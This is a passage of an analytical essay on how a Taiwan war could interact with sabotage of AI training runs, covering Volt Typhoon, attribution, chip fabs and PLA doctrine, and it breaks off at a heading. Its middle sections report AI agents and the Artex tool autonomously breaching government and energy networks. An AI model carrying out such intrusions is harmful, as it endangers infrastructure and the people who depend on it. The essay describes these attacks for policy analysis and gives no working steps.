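The hackers had broken into organizations mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. These organizations were on the American mainland and in US territories, including Guam, where American forces have major bases they would probably use in a war over Taiwan. Some were small organizations that provided critical services to larger ones or to important places. In some networks, the hackers had kept their access for at least five years.

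The American agencies concluded with high confidence that this was prepositioning, gaining hidden access to a rival's networks in peacetime to disrupt them later. The hackers' choice of targets didn't fit ordinary spying, and once inside, they did little except explore and maintain their access. They returned to the same organizations for years to steal fresh passwords, and security companies found that the hackers took no other data. They also tried to reach the systems that run physical equipment. In one confirmed case, they had entered one control system and could have entered a second.

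The same day, the American transportation security agency published a statement (TSA, 2024) in which officials described a shift in Chinese hacking from espionage toward prepositioning. They warned that attacks during a major crisis could endanger Americans and hinder military readiness.

This is fairly strong evidence of purpose, but it came from many victims over several years. A power company that found one intruder could not have seen the pattern. The agencies also reached this assessment nine months after their first public warning, far longer than a president would have in a crisis.

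The American agencies said the hackers' access would let them, for example, tamper with server-room cooling and disrupt energy controls. Both kinds of attack appear on the MAIM escalation ladder, so the access that the agencies interpreted as preparation for a conflict could also help a government stop a training run.

### What Chinese officials have said about Taiwan

Chinese officials used to tell their American counterparts that Volt Typhoon was a criminal group, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, they reportedly came close to accepting responsibility. The Chinese delegation linked years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities, airports and other sites to growing American support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal account that relies on unnamed sources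 and is quoted in Bruce Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025).

*China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) identifies the speaker as Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry. A former American official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. China's foreign ministry rejected the story as a "distortion of facts", according to a Global Times headline that one of Schneier's readers quoted.

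If the Journal's account is right, Beijing has told Washington that intrusions into American infrastructure are about Taiwan. American officials would probably interpret the next intrusion the same way, even if China acted out of fear of superintelligence.

The account also suggests that prepositioning need not show an intention to fight. Beijing may not mind Washington finding some of its hackers if the discovery makes an American president more reluctant to join a war. It could therefore use the same access as a deterrent in peacetime and as a weapon later.

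### Chinese accusations against the United States

Beijing makes similar accusations against Washington. In March 2020, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 accused the CIA of hacking Chinese aviation, oil and government organizations for 11 years. In Fortune, Hackett (2020) doubted that China would act on the claim, because governments tacitly accept some kinds of spying. Hackett added that, as far as anyone could tell, American hackers had broken into networks to gather intelligence, whereas Chinese hackers often stole trade secrets.

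More recent Chinese accusations go beyond spying. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games. The alleged targets included the surrounding province's energy, transportation, water and communications systems, almost the same sectors that Volt Typhoon entered in the United States. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the center that keeps the country's official time, and warned that an attack there could disrupt power supplies, finance and communications.

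Outsiders can do little to check these claims, and Beijing has an interest in making them while it faces accusations itself. But they aren't implausible. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed malware in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning and partly to prepare for a conflict, though Trump denied the report.

If Chinese investigators found American hackers in a power company's network while aircraft carriers were heading toward Taiwan, they would have the same problem as their American counterparts. They might suspect that Washington wanted to stop a Chinese AI project or to cut power to the ports from which an invasion fleet would sail. They would also have reason to suspect ordinary espionage.

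### The July 2026 breach in Taiwan

A July 2026 breach in Taiwan shows that investigators may learn little about an attack's purpose even when they recover a lot of evidence. Hackers used a team of AI agents to break into government networks. The Israeli company Dream reconstructed the campaign from the hackers' working files, which numbered about 1,400 according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. Up to eight agents worked at once, each on its own target or technique, in 12 waves over about four days.

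CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 accounts and copied about 2,500 personnel records. When one method failed, they tried another. They extended the attack to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The notes to Webster and Wiley's podcast *Inside the AI Hack That Hunted Taiwan's Energy Vulnerabilities* (2026) describe weaknesses in the island's energy systems as a primary target.

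Experts disagree about how independent the AI agents were. The head of Taiwan's internet registry called the attack the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government, while Taiwan's digital ministry described a mix of conventional hacking and AI agents. In AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), the security researcher Cris Thomas pointed out that a person still had to choose the targets and set the objective. Those choices would reveal the purpose of the attack, but they are the hardest part of it to infer from what the agents did.

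Dream said it had recovered the agents' complete workspace, far more than investigators usually get, but it did not name a culprit. Internal documents were in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland. Experts therefore suspect a link to China, but they could not say whether a government or a private group was behind the attack. Taiwan's ministry said only that the hackers were overseas, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026).

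The stolen personnel records suggest spying, while the interest in energy companies suggests preparation for a blackout. A blackout would help a blockade or an invasion, but it would also stop the factories that make American AI chips. Investigators' public findings don't rule out any of these aims.

Other intrusions in Taiwan are just as hard to interpret. The island's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025, probably including many trivial attempts. Hackers also probed energy companies' control systems and planted malware, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The digital ministry thinks hostile forces may already have hidden malware in critical infrastructure for use in a war, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

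The bureau also found that some attacks coincided with Chinese military drills. Those drills ended without a war, so a hack during a drill is weaker evidence of a coming invasion than it may seem.

### Background noise in autumn 2026

Investigators also have to separate state sabotage from a growing number of other attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but AI let them work faster and at lower cost.

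Artex is a free tool that lets an AI model carry out most of a hacking operation. Both criminals and states use it, according to Greig (2026), *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. The FBI warned that people with little technical skill could use it, and that some intruders had gained privileged access in under three hours. The FBI alert, which the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces, lists energy, defense and semiconductors among the industries that attackers have targeted with the tool. Its developer, a Chinese engineer, denied responsibility for its misuse and took the code down, but copies still circulate. Finding Artex in an American power company would therefore be poor evidence that Beijing had sent the hackers.

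Other clues can also mislead. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on December 5, reports automated campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. (The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as a Trump executive order requires.) It cautions that an internet address behind an attack may later belong to a harmless service, and that hackers can fake the labels their software uses to identify itself. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the FBI did not say who was responsible.

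A government could use a tool like Artex to disguise its sabotage as a crime, and a criminal gang's attack could be mistaken for a government's. Other states are also possible suspects. American energy companies were already on guard against Iranian retaliation in 2026, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* (2026).

For now, investigators can probably distinguish some of this activity from the most careful state operations. The NCSC finds the new tools noisy and easy to detect, whereas Volt Typhoon relied on real accounts and software already on the victims' computers. But the NCSC warns that future tools may be quieter, and security teams busy with noisy intruders have less time to look for quiet ones.

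Accidents make it harder to tell sabotage from preparation for war. In mid-November 2026, a string of outages hit Microsoft 365, American banks and the NSA, and a separate failure grounded flights across the United States. According to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026), the FBI published its Artex alert as the outages were spreading, but officials did not link any of them to the tool or to a cyberattack. If the outages had come a week or two sooner, American officials would have been trying to explain them during China's unannounced exercise around Taiwan.

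### How much an intrusion should raise the alarm

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an intrusion should worry a government. Let *p* be the probability of a military attack before anyone finds the intrusion. Let *a* be the chance that a grid intrusion appears if an attack is coming, and *b* the chance that one appears if no attack is coming. Once the intrusion appears, the probability of an attack is:

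*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1, so an intrusion is six times as likely before an attack as at other times. In a calm period, officials might start with a 5% probability of attack, and the intrusion would raise it to 24%. In a Taiwan crisis they might start at 30%, and the same intrusion would raise it to 72%.

If rival states routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects through the power grid, intrusions would be common even when no attack was coming, and *b* might rise to 0.4. All of these inputs are illustrative.

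| Grid sabotage against AI | Calm period (starting at 5%) | Taiwan crisis (starting at 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare (*b* = 0.1) | 24% | 72% |
| Routine (*b* = 0.4) | 7% | 39% |

In a hypothetical set of 100 such crises, 30 end in an attack, and an intrusion appears before 18 of those attacks. If AI sabotage is rare, an intrusion also appears in seven of the 70 crises that end peacefully. A government that puts its forces on alert whenever it thinks an attack is more likely than not would do so in all 25 crises with an intrusion, and would be right in 18 of them.

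If AI sabotage is routine, an intrusion appears in 28 of the 70 peaceful crises. The same government would now put the probability of attack at 39% after each intrusion and would not go on alert. It would avoid the seven false alarms but be unready for the 18 attacks it would otherwise have caught.

This assumes that officials know how common AI sabotage has become. If they still thought it was rare, they would estimate a 72% chance of attack when the correct figure was 39%. They would go on alert 46 times, and 28 of those alerts would be false. Routine sabotage could therefore cause either complacency or overreaction, depending on whether officials knew how common it was.

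Finding no intrusion in the grid would also be less reassuring if sabotage were routine. It would lower the probability of attack in a crisis from 30% to only 22%, compared with 16% if sabotage were rare.

Officials would also have to ask how long the hackers had been in the networks. Power companies would search much harder during a crisis, so an intrusion they discovered then might have begun years earlier. Some of Volt Typhoon's footholds were already in place when China held large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, and no invasion followed.

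### What this means for an agreed ladder

The example gives some support to the proposal that both governments should know the escalation ladder in advance, because officials who knew that AI sabotage was routine would put the chance of an attack at 39% instead of 72%.

But they would make the same estimate if an attack were coming. A government planning to invade Taiwan could therefore pass off its preparations as AI sabotage. If Beijing privately assured Washington that an intrusion was aimed only at a training run, American officials would have to consider that an invader would say the same thing. And a president who saw a 39% chance of war would probably still send ships toward Taiwan, which Beijing might take as preparation for an American attack.

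An agreed escalation ladder would prevent misreading only if AI sabotage looked different from preparation for war. For example, the two governments could agree not to sabotage AI projects through any power system that also supplies bases, ports or cities. An intrusion into a shared grid would then still be a useful warning of war, while tampering with a data center's own generators would suggest AI sabotage. Some large sites generate their own power, including xAI's in Memphis, but many depend on the public grid.

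Such an agreement would be hard to verify, and it would rule out one of the easiest ways to stop a training run. Disabling a power plant that supplies both a data center and a naval base would be milder than firing a missile at the data center, but easier to mistake for the start of a war over Taiwan.

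## Taiwan's chip fabs and AI server plants as targets

American AI depends partly on factories in the Taiwanese cities of Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan. Unlike a cyberattack on a power plant in the United States, an attack on these factories would harm Taiwan, which China claims, as well as American AI companies. Washington would therefore find it hard to treat it as a matter of AI alone.

### How much of the supply chain is in Taiwan

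TSMC made over 90% of the most advanced AI chips in 2025, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). Its share of all contract chipmaking, broadly defined, is much smaller. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects it to be 44% in 2026.

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin (2026), gives a similar figure in *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, putting Taiwan's share of the world's AI servers at roughly 90%. Lin was arguing that Washington cannot do without Taiwan. The figure probably includes servers that Taiwanese companies assemble in Mexico and elsewhere, so the share built on the island is likely lower.

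Advanced packaging, which joins processors to fast memory, may be the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain. TSMC's main method is CoWoS, for which Zeng reports a capacity target of 125,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month. That is still too little to meet demand. Domino Theory, a news outlet that covers Taiwan, reports a shortfall of about 20% in June 2026, with Nvidia holding over half of the capacity. TSMC is also adding much of its new packaging capacity in Taiwan. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* describes TSMC turning sugarcane fields around the city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

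TSMC's Arizona site is some way behind its fabs in Taiwan. The company broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 2026, but only one fab there is making chips in volume, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That fab uses the N4 process and will make more than 100 million chips for Apple products this year. It has also produced wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips need a 3-nanometer process, which TSMC plans to run in volume in Arizona from the second half of 2027. The company's monthly target for 3-nanometer wafers is 165,000, according to Zeng, whereas TSMC says only that the whole Arizona site will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month.

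American companies still depend on Taiwan even when their wafers are made in Arizona. David Feith, a former White House technology official quoted in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026), says those wafers have to go back to the island for advanced packaging. TSMC started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Domino Theory expects the plant to open in 2028 and to need at least another year to produce a high share of working chips.

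### Why fabs are fragile, and how long recovery might take

A chip takes about three months to go through a TSMC production line, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware. An interruption to the supply of power or very pure water during that time can spoil the wafers on the line. The power depends on imported fuel, and TSMC trucked in water during a 2021 drought.

The fabs also depend on foreign technology and technicians. Haver Analytics lists imported tools, foreign chip designs and geographic concentration among the industry's weaknesses. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Evertiq's *ASML* points out that each machine needs many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay through an invasion. A war could therefore stop the fabs even if no one attacked them.

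Recovery would take days or weeks after a short power cut, but years if the machines were lost. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world output of processors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

Based on TSMC's second Arizona fab, 20 months seems optimistic. The company finished the building in 2025 and expects volume production in the second half of 2027, so it needs about two years to equip and tune a single fab, in peacetime and with its own engineers. Competitors would have to do this at many sites at once, without the knowledge that a fairly small number of TSMC staff reportedly hold. The 15-year estimate would require much of the rest of the supply chain to collapse too.

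### From tampering to bombardment

Covert tampering, which the MAIM paper places low on its escalation ladder, is the only form of attack on Taiwan's chip plants that could easily pass as something else. In August 2018, a computer virus halted production at several TSMC fabs for up to three days. The company blamed a mistake in installing software on a new machine. If this happened during a Chinese exercise, few people would accept that explanation at first.

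Investigators could infer a saboteur's motive partly from where the damage was. CoWoS packaging lines mainly serve AI chips, so a fault confined to them would suggest that someone wanted to slow AI. Sabotage of a wafer fab could equally be aimed at phone makers or at Taiwan's economy. Most governments would not call tampering an act of war unless it hurt people or destroyed a lot of equipment.

Cutting off the fabs' power would be much harder to present as AI sabotage, because they share a grid with homes, hospitals and air-defense radars. A failure at one substation could be an accident or a narrow attack, but a blackout across the island would look like preparation for an invasion. Many governments would treat such a blackout as a use of force if people died.

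Finished chips are light and valuable, so most leave Taiwan by air. To stop these shipments, China would have to interfere with cargo flights, which would affect everyone who uses the airports. China could also do some damage without touching Taiwan. Feith warns that Beijing could use its control over older, simpler chips to coerce other countries, as it did with rare earths. AI servers contain many of these chips, so an export ban could slow server assembly. A ban would be economic pressure rather than an act of war, and Beijing could plausibly say that it concerned only AI.

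A full blockade of one state by another is an act of war. Even if Beijing called it law enforcement, few people in Taipei or Washington would mistake it for AI sabotage. As fuel stocks fell, the fabs would run short of power, and Taiwan's government would have to choose between supplying them and supplying homes.

But a blockade could leave the buildings and machines intact, so Beijing could use them as leverage in negotiations. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that, as part of a settlement, Washington might loosen export controls or let China have technology from TSMC or ASML. Beijing could thus improve its position in AI without sabotaging any American project.

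Bombing the fabs would be an act of war against Taiwan, however Beijing described it. If a packaging plant in Texas were empty, a single missile aimed at it would be on the kinetic rung of the MAIM escalation ladder. The same strike in Taiwan would be the first Chinese missile to hit the island, and Taiwanese commanders would have to assume that more were coming. Even if Beijing announced that it wanted only to slow American AI, it would be asking Taipei to tolerate an attack on its own territory over a dispute between China and the United States.

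### Who would lose more compute

If production stopped, American companies would lose most of their new chips but keep those they already had. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips with the same rated processing power. It estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, against 880,000 for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The total installed worldwide had just passed 15 million in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Nvidia's projected output for 2026 would therefore exceed the total installed worldwide at the start of the year.

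Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Adding Nvidia's 2026 output to the January total gives roughly 38 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027. At the same shares, the United States would have about 27 million of these and China about 4 million.

If Taiwanese production then stops, Arizona adds nothing, because nobody can package its wafers, and Huawei keeps up its 2026 pace. Without the stoppage, the world would have added another 23 million in the same proportions as before.

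| Installed compute, in millions of H100-equivalents | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 27 | 3.8 | 7 to 1 |
| End of 2027, production continues | 44 | 6.1 | 7 to 1 |
| End of 2027, Taiwanese production stops | 27 | 4.7 | 6 to 1 |
| End of 2029, production still stopped, Huawei's output doubling in 2028 and 2029 | 27 | 10 | 3 to 1 |

The United States would forgo about 17 million H100-equivalents in the first year, some 12 times China's loss of about 1.4 million. Yet the American lead would shrink only slightly that year, and it would still be nearly three to one after three years of fast growth in Huawei's output. The calculation doesn't account for chips wearing out. It also leaves out the chips TSMC makes for Google, Amazon and AMD, which would increase both the American stock and the American loss. Intel and packaging companies outside Taiwan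 could probably save some of Arizona's output.

The lost growth would force leading AI companies that had planned on it to change their plans quickly. OpenAI's computing power, for example, grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. However, the leading labs use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, and much of that serves ordinary customers. In an emergency, the US government could press these companies to turn some of it over to a frontier project. Losing the fabs would therefore do little to stop an American project that was a few months from success, though it would slow one that was several years away much more.

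### How much China can make for itself

Estimates of China's AI chip production differ. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg's sources for a target of up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into a chip. Huawei's main AI chips each contain two processor dies, so this would be only about 800,000 chips. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which it considered very aggressive, and still found that Huawei's computing power would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%.

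In 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, was more optimistic about China's factories. It forecast that SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and would no longer be Huawei's bottleneck. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC still gets far fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does, and that a Huawei chip takes about eight months to make from start to finish.

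Epoch AI considers memory the main obstacle. About a third of Huawei's expected 2026 output uses foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The doubling in the table is therefore optimistic for China.

China also has more to lose from a halt at TSMC than its own production figures suggest. The Decoder reports that Huawei got around export controls to stockpile over 2.9 million TSMC-made dies. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, though the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

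Legal imports could become larger still. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a new American rule could allow exports of up to a million chips no more powerful than Nvidia's H200. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so that would exceed Huawei's entire 2026 output. But few of these sales may happen, because Nvidia's chief executive has said the company's share of the Chinese market has dropped to zero.

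Outside AI, China may be more exposed than the United States to a halt in Taiwan's chip production. Epoch AI traced chips through both economies and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks. Chinese factories put ordinary chips into many kinds of goods, from cars to washing machines. So although a halt could damage American AI more than Chinese AI, it could also do more damage to China's economy than to America's.

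### Threats to destroy or disable the fabs

Taiwan might destroy its chip fabs itself. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. They doubted that the United States could still credibly threaten to defeat an invasion, so they wanted China to expect that even a successful one would be ruinous.

McKinney and Harris suggested that an automatic mechanism might destroy the fabs once an invasion was confirmed, so that Beijing could not hope Taipei would change its mind at the last minute. They compared this threat to Sweden's warning to Germany in the Second World War that it might destroy its own iron mines. Under their plan, the United States and its allies would also prepare to evacuate the engineers and cut off chip exports to China. Taiwan could also publicize plans to fire missiles at Chinese fabs, including SMIC's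 in Shanghai. McKinney and Harris did not think any single punishment would be enough, and they wanted Washington to reassure Beijing that it would not support Taiwan's independence.

They recognized that the threat would be hard to believe, because Taiwan would be destroying its own livelihood in a war it might be losing anyway. The automatic mechanism is meant to solve this problem, but in a crisis that also involved AI sabotage, a false alarm could set it off, and hackers might try to trigger or disable it. It would also do nothing against a blockade, which might never lead to an invasion.

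A reply in The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC would help China, because Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles and the island would lose the industry that gives other countries a reason to care about it. The reply argues that a chip embargo would be better because it would deny China the products without destroying the factories.

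Taiwanese officials have also objected to blowing up the fabs. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's intelligence chief, said this was unnecessary because China could not run them without foreign equipment. After an American congressman raised the idea in 2023, Taiwan's defense minister said the armed forces would not tolerate it.

Disabling the equipment remotely would be less drastic. In 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC and ASML have ways to shut down the EUV machines remotely if China invades (South China Morning Post, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). ASML reassured the Dutch government that it could do so, and the Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion. Both companies declined to comment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had suggested that an invasion would make the factories unusable, according to Innovation Origins.

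A threat to shut down EUV machines from abroad is easier to believe than a threat to demolish the fabs, since nobody would have to blow up a building and Taipei might not have to give the order. But packaging plants, server plants and many older fabs do not use EUV machines, so a Chinese occupier could still capture those. Hackers might also look for a way to trigger the shutdown themselves. If a group of EUV machines stopped during a Chinese mobilization, TSMC would have to find out whether ASML, a saboteur or a software fault was responsible, and Beijing might conclude that the other side was preparing for war.

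### Do the fabs restrain Beijing?

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield". They argue that China will not risk a war that could wreck its own chip supply, and that the United States will not abandon an island its economy depends on. Epoch AI's exposure estimate supports the claim about China.

The Council on Foreign Relations article on Taiwan and the AI race argues that Taiwan's chip industry was never a complete shield, because Beijing's claim to the island does not rest on chips. China's economic reason for restraint also seems to be weakening. McKinney and Harris could point out that China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, but if Chinese regulators do stop leading companies from using TSMC, a threat to destroy TSMC's most advanced fabs will frighten Beijing less.

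If an AI race led Chinese leaders to think that American AI threatened their survival, they might accept losing 1.4 million H100-equivalents a year to deprive the United States of 17 million. Taiwan's threat to destroy its fabs could then make an invasion more likely, because Beijing would want them destroyed.

This reasoning holds only for some timelines to superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 or soon after, as some forecasters now expect, destroying the fabs would come too late. If it is decades away, other countries would have time to replace much of the lost production, and China would have suffered the economic damage for a temporary gain. Beijing would benefit most if superintelligence were perhaps three to eight years away and needed far more chips than now exist.

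Even then, China would usually do better to threaten the fabs than to destroy them, because destroying them would end its bargaining power and give Washington a strong reason to fight. The calculation would change if China were already at war over Taiwan for other reasons. It would by then have suffered much of the economic damage, and if the invasion were failing, its commanders might see little reason to leave the fabs intact to supply American AI.

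## Chinese doctrine on attacking an enemy's information systems

How far a Taiwan war would spread to AI projects depends partly on what Chinese officers have planned to attack. For more than two decades, they have written about winning wars by paralyzing the linked command, information and supply systems that an enemy's forces depend on, an approach called systems-destruction warfare. Some American data centers serve the US military and might count as part of those systems. Chinese officers also expect a modern war to begin with attacks on information systems, which could affect how they interpret American sabotage.

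### Winning by paralysis

The most detailed early account of this doctrine in English is *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a RAND study that draws on Chinese military textbooks, journals and newspapers. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, developed the doctrine after watching American-led campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999. Much of Yugoslavia's army survived the bombing, but Yugoslavia still lost. Chinese writers concluded that an attacker doesn't need to destroy enemy forces if it can stop them from working together.

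In this theory, each side fights with an "operational system", a combination of forces assembled for a particular campaign. Chinese texts usually divide it into five parts: command, firepower, reconnaissance, support (including logistics and communications), and "information confrontation", which means attacking the enemy's information and defending one's own. An enemy whose operational system stops functioning "loses the will and ability to resist". Wuthnow adds in *PLA Systems Attack* that the attacker's own system must keep working.

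Missiles, hacking and jamming can all cause this paralysis. Engstrom found four kinds of target in the texts, listed here in rough order of importance. PLA writers were still debating the details. The last column is an inference about where American AI might fit.

| Target | What the texts recommend attacking | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of information | Data links and important network sites | Cables and satellite links between a cloud and forces in the Pacific |
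| Essential elements | Capabilities such as command, reconnaissance and firepower | Software that sorts sensor data or suggests targets |
| Architecture | The physical sites behind those capabilities | Data centers that run the software |
| Timing and tempo | The cycle of finding a target, ordering an attack, striking and checking the result | A short outage just before an order to fire |

A training run for the next frontier model doesn't fit any of these rows. It contributes nothing to the current battle, so an officer following the theory would have little reason to attack it.

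Chinese texts put information first because everything else depends on it. A ship without radar or communications is much less dangerous, so attacks on networks make later attacks easier. One text recommends seeking dominance in information first, then in air and space, and then on land and at sea. Western analysts infer from these texts how China would open a war. OODA Loop's *What You Should Know About China's Destruction Warfare Doctrine* expects China to disrupt communications and satellites early and to start the conflict when its enemy is unprepared.

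The theory also covers fairly ordinary fighting. APAN's *PLA Systems Warfare* cites heavy rocket artillery destroying enemy radars as an example. Engstrom warned that many of the systems described in the texts were aspirational, since the PLA did not then consider itself fully mechanized, let alone networked.

### The 2024 reorganization and "intelligentized" war

The PLA has since reorganized the forces that would carry out such attacks. From the end of 2015, a single organization, the Strategic Support Force, handled space, cyber and electronic warfare. In April 2024, Xi replaced it with an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, which runs and protects the military's networks. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the armed forces.

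China's defense ministry said at the time that the Cyberspace Force would detect and counter network intrusions. Outside analysts generally believe it also conducts offensive operations. If so, the officers investigating suspected American sabotage of a Chinese AI project might belong to the same force preparing to attack American networks. They would know what an opening attack should look like, but they might also be inclined to mistake sabotage for one.

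The theory has changed less than the organization. The Pentagon still considers it China's likely "principal theory guiding its way of war", according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study links the theory to a newer concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps find and strike the weak points in an enemy's systems. Chinese officials describe modernization as a progression from mechanized to networked forces, and then to "intelligentized" forces, which use AI.

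Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 AI-related purchasing requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for software to track ships and submarines, interfere with satellite communications or propose targets. Others were for tools to find hidden access points in networks, lure intruders into decoy systems and trace where they came from. Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The requests show what the PLA wanted, but not whether it got working systems, and they exclude anything classified.

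### What Chinese officers have written about AGI

The PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, published a full-page article on AGI and warfare in January 2025, weeks before Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote the article, work at China's National Defense University, which trains the country's most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

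Rong and Hu disagree with the common view that AI can only improve existing weapons and that hopes for it may prove exaggerated, as hopes for cyber weapons did. They think the military already uses AI in ways that go beyond improving weapons, and they expect AGI to be far more disruptive because it would speed up science. In their view, AGI could reduce miscalculation by improving intelligence, but it could also make leaders overconfident. They write that AGI would favor the attacker, which would make striking first the best defense and raise the risk of war. They think it would be easy to overestimate an opponent's AGI, and urge readers to prepare for a surprise attack using AGI.

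This is close to the fear behind MAIM, and it weakens the claim that nobody in the Chinese military takes AGI seriously. But Rong and Hu write about wars fought with AGI and do not propose sabotaging a foreign project before it succeeds. Their article is also not doctrine; it ran in a discussion forum, though one that military editors vet. Chinese military writing on AI has since concentrated on practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

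### Whether the doctrine makes American data centers targets

The US military buys much of its computing from the companies that dominate AI infrastructure. In December 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The contracts cover secret and unclassified work, from headquarters to units in the field. In July 2025 the Pentagon also gave AI developers including OpenAI and Google contracts worth up to $200 million each.

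Chinese texts offer some support for attacking such companies. A 2013 textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, quoted in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, says that Chinese forces could "infiltrate, attack, and paralyze" an enemy's important civilian networks. It doesn't mention AI data centers, and it appeared years before militaries relied on them. It is an inference that the passage covers them, though a reasonable one for any data center that processes targeting data or schedules troop movements.

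A Chinese planner would still have to consider whether hitting a data center would paralyze anything. Engstrom's sources advise attacking bottlenecks, but cloud companies design their services to avoid them. Amazon divides each of its main cloud regions into at least three groups of data centers. An attacker with an independent 50 percent chance of disabling each of three groups would disable all three only one time in eight. Companies also keep the government's most secret work in separate facilities, so an attack on an ordinary commercial site would miss it. Cutting the cables and satellite links to Guam would probably do more to isolate American forces, and such links are listed as a priority in the first row of the table.

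The software that data centers share is more vulnerable than the buildings themselves. In October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic within Amazon's Northern Virginia region disrupted websites and apps around the world, although the data centers were undamaged. If Chinese hackers tried to slow an American military deployment by causing a similar failure, they might also interrupt AI training on the same cloud. American officials could then mistake a military attack for an attempt to stop the development of superintelligence.

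The deployment of American forces is a plausible target because much of it depends on unclassified networks and private shipping companies. If those forces arrived two weeks late, a quick invasion might already have succeeded. Beijing would not need physical attacks like Iran's on Amazon's data centers to cause that delay, and using missiles on American soil would risk a much larger war.

The doctrine therefore gives China a military reason to disrupt some commercial clouds, but only a weak reason to destroy the largest AI training sites. This suggests that a Taiwan war would lead China to sabotage AI companies, but mostly because they supply the US military. In a long war, China could have a stronger reason to attack the training sites if the United States moved military work onto them, or if Beijing thought it had.

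### The American preference for striking networks early

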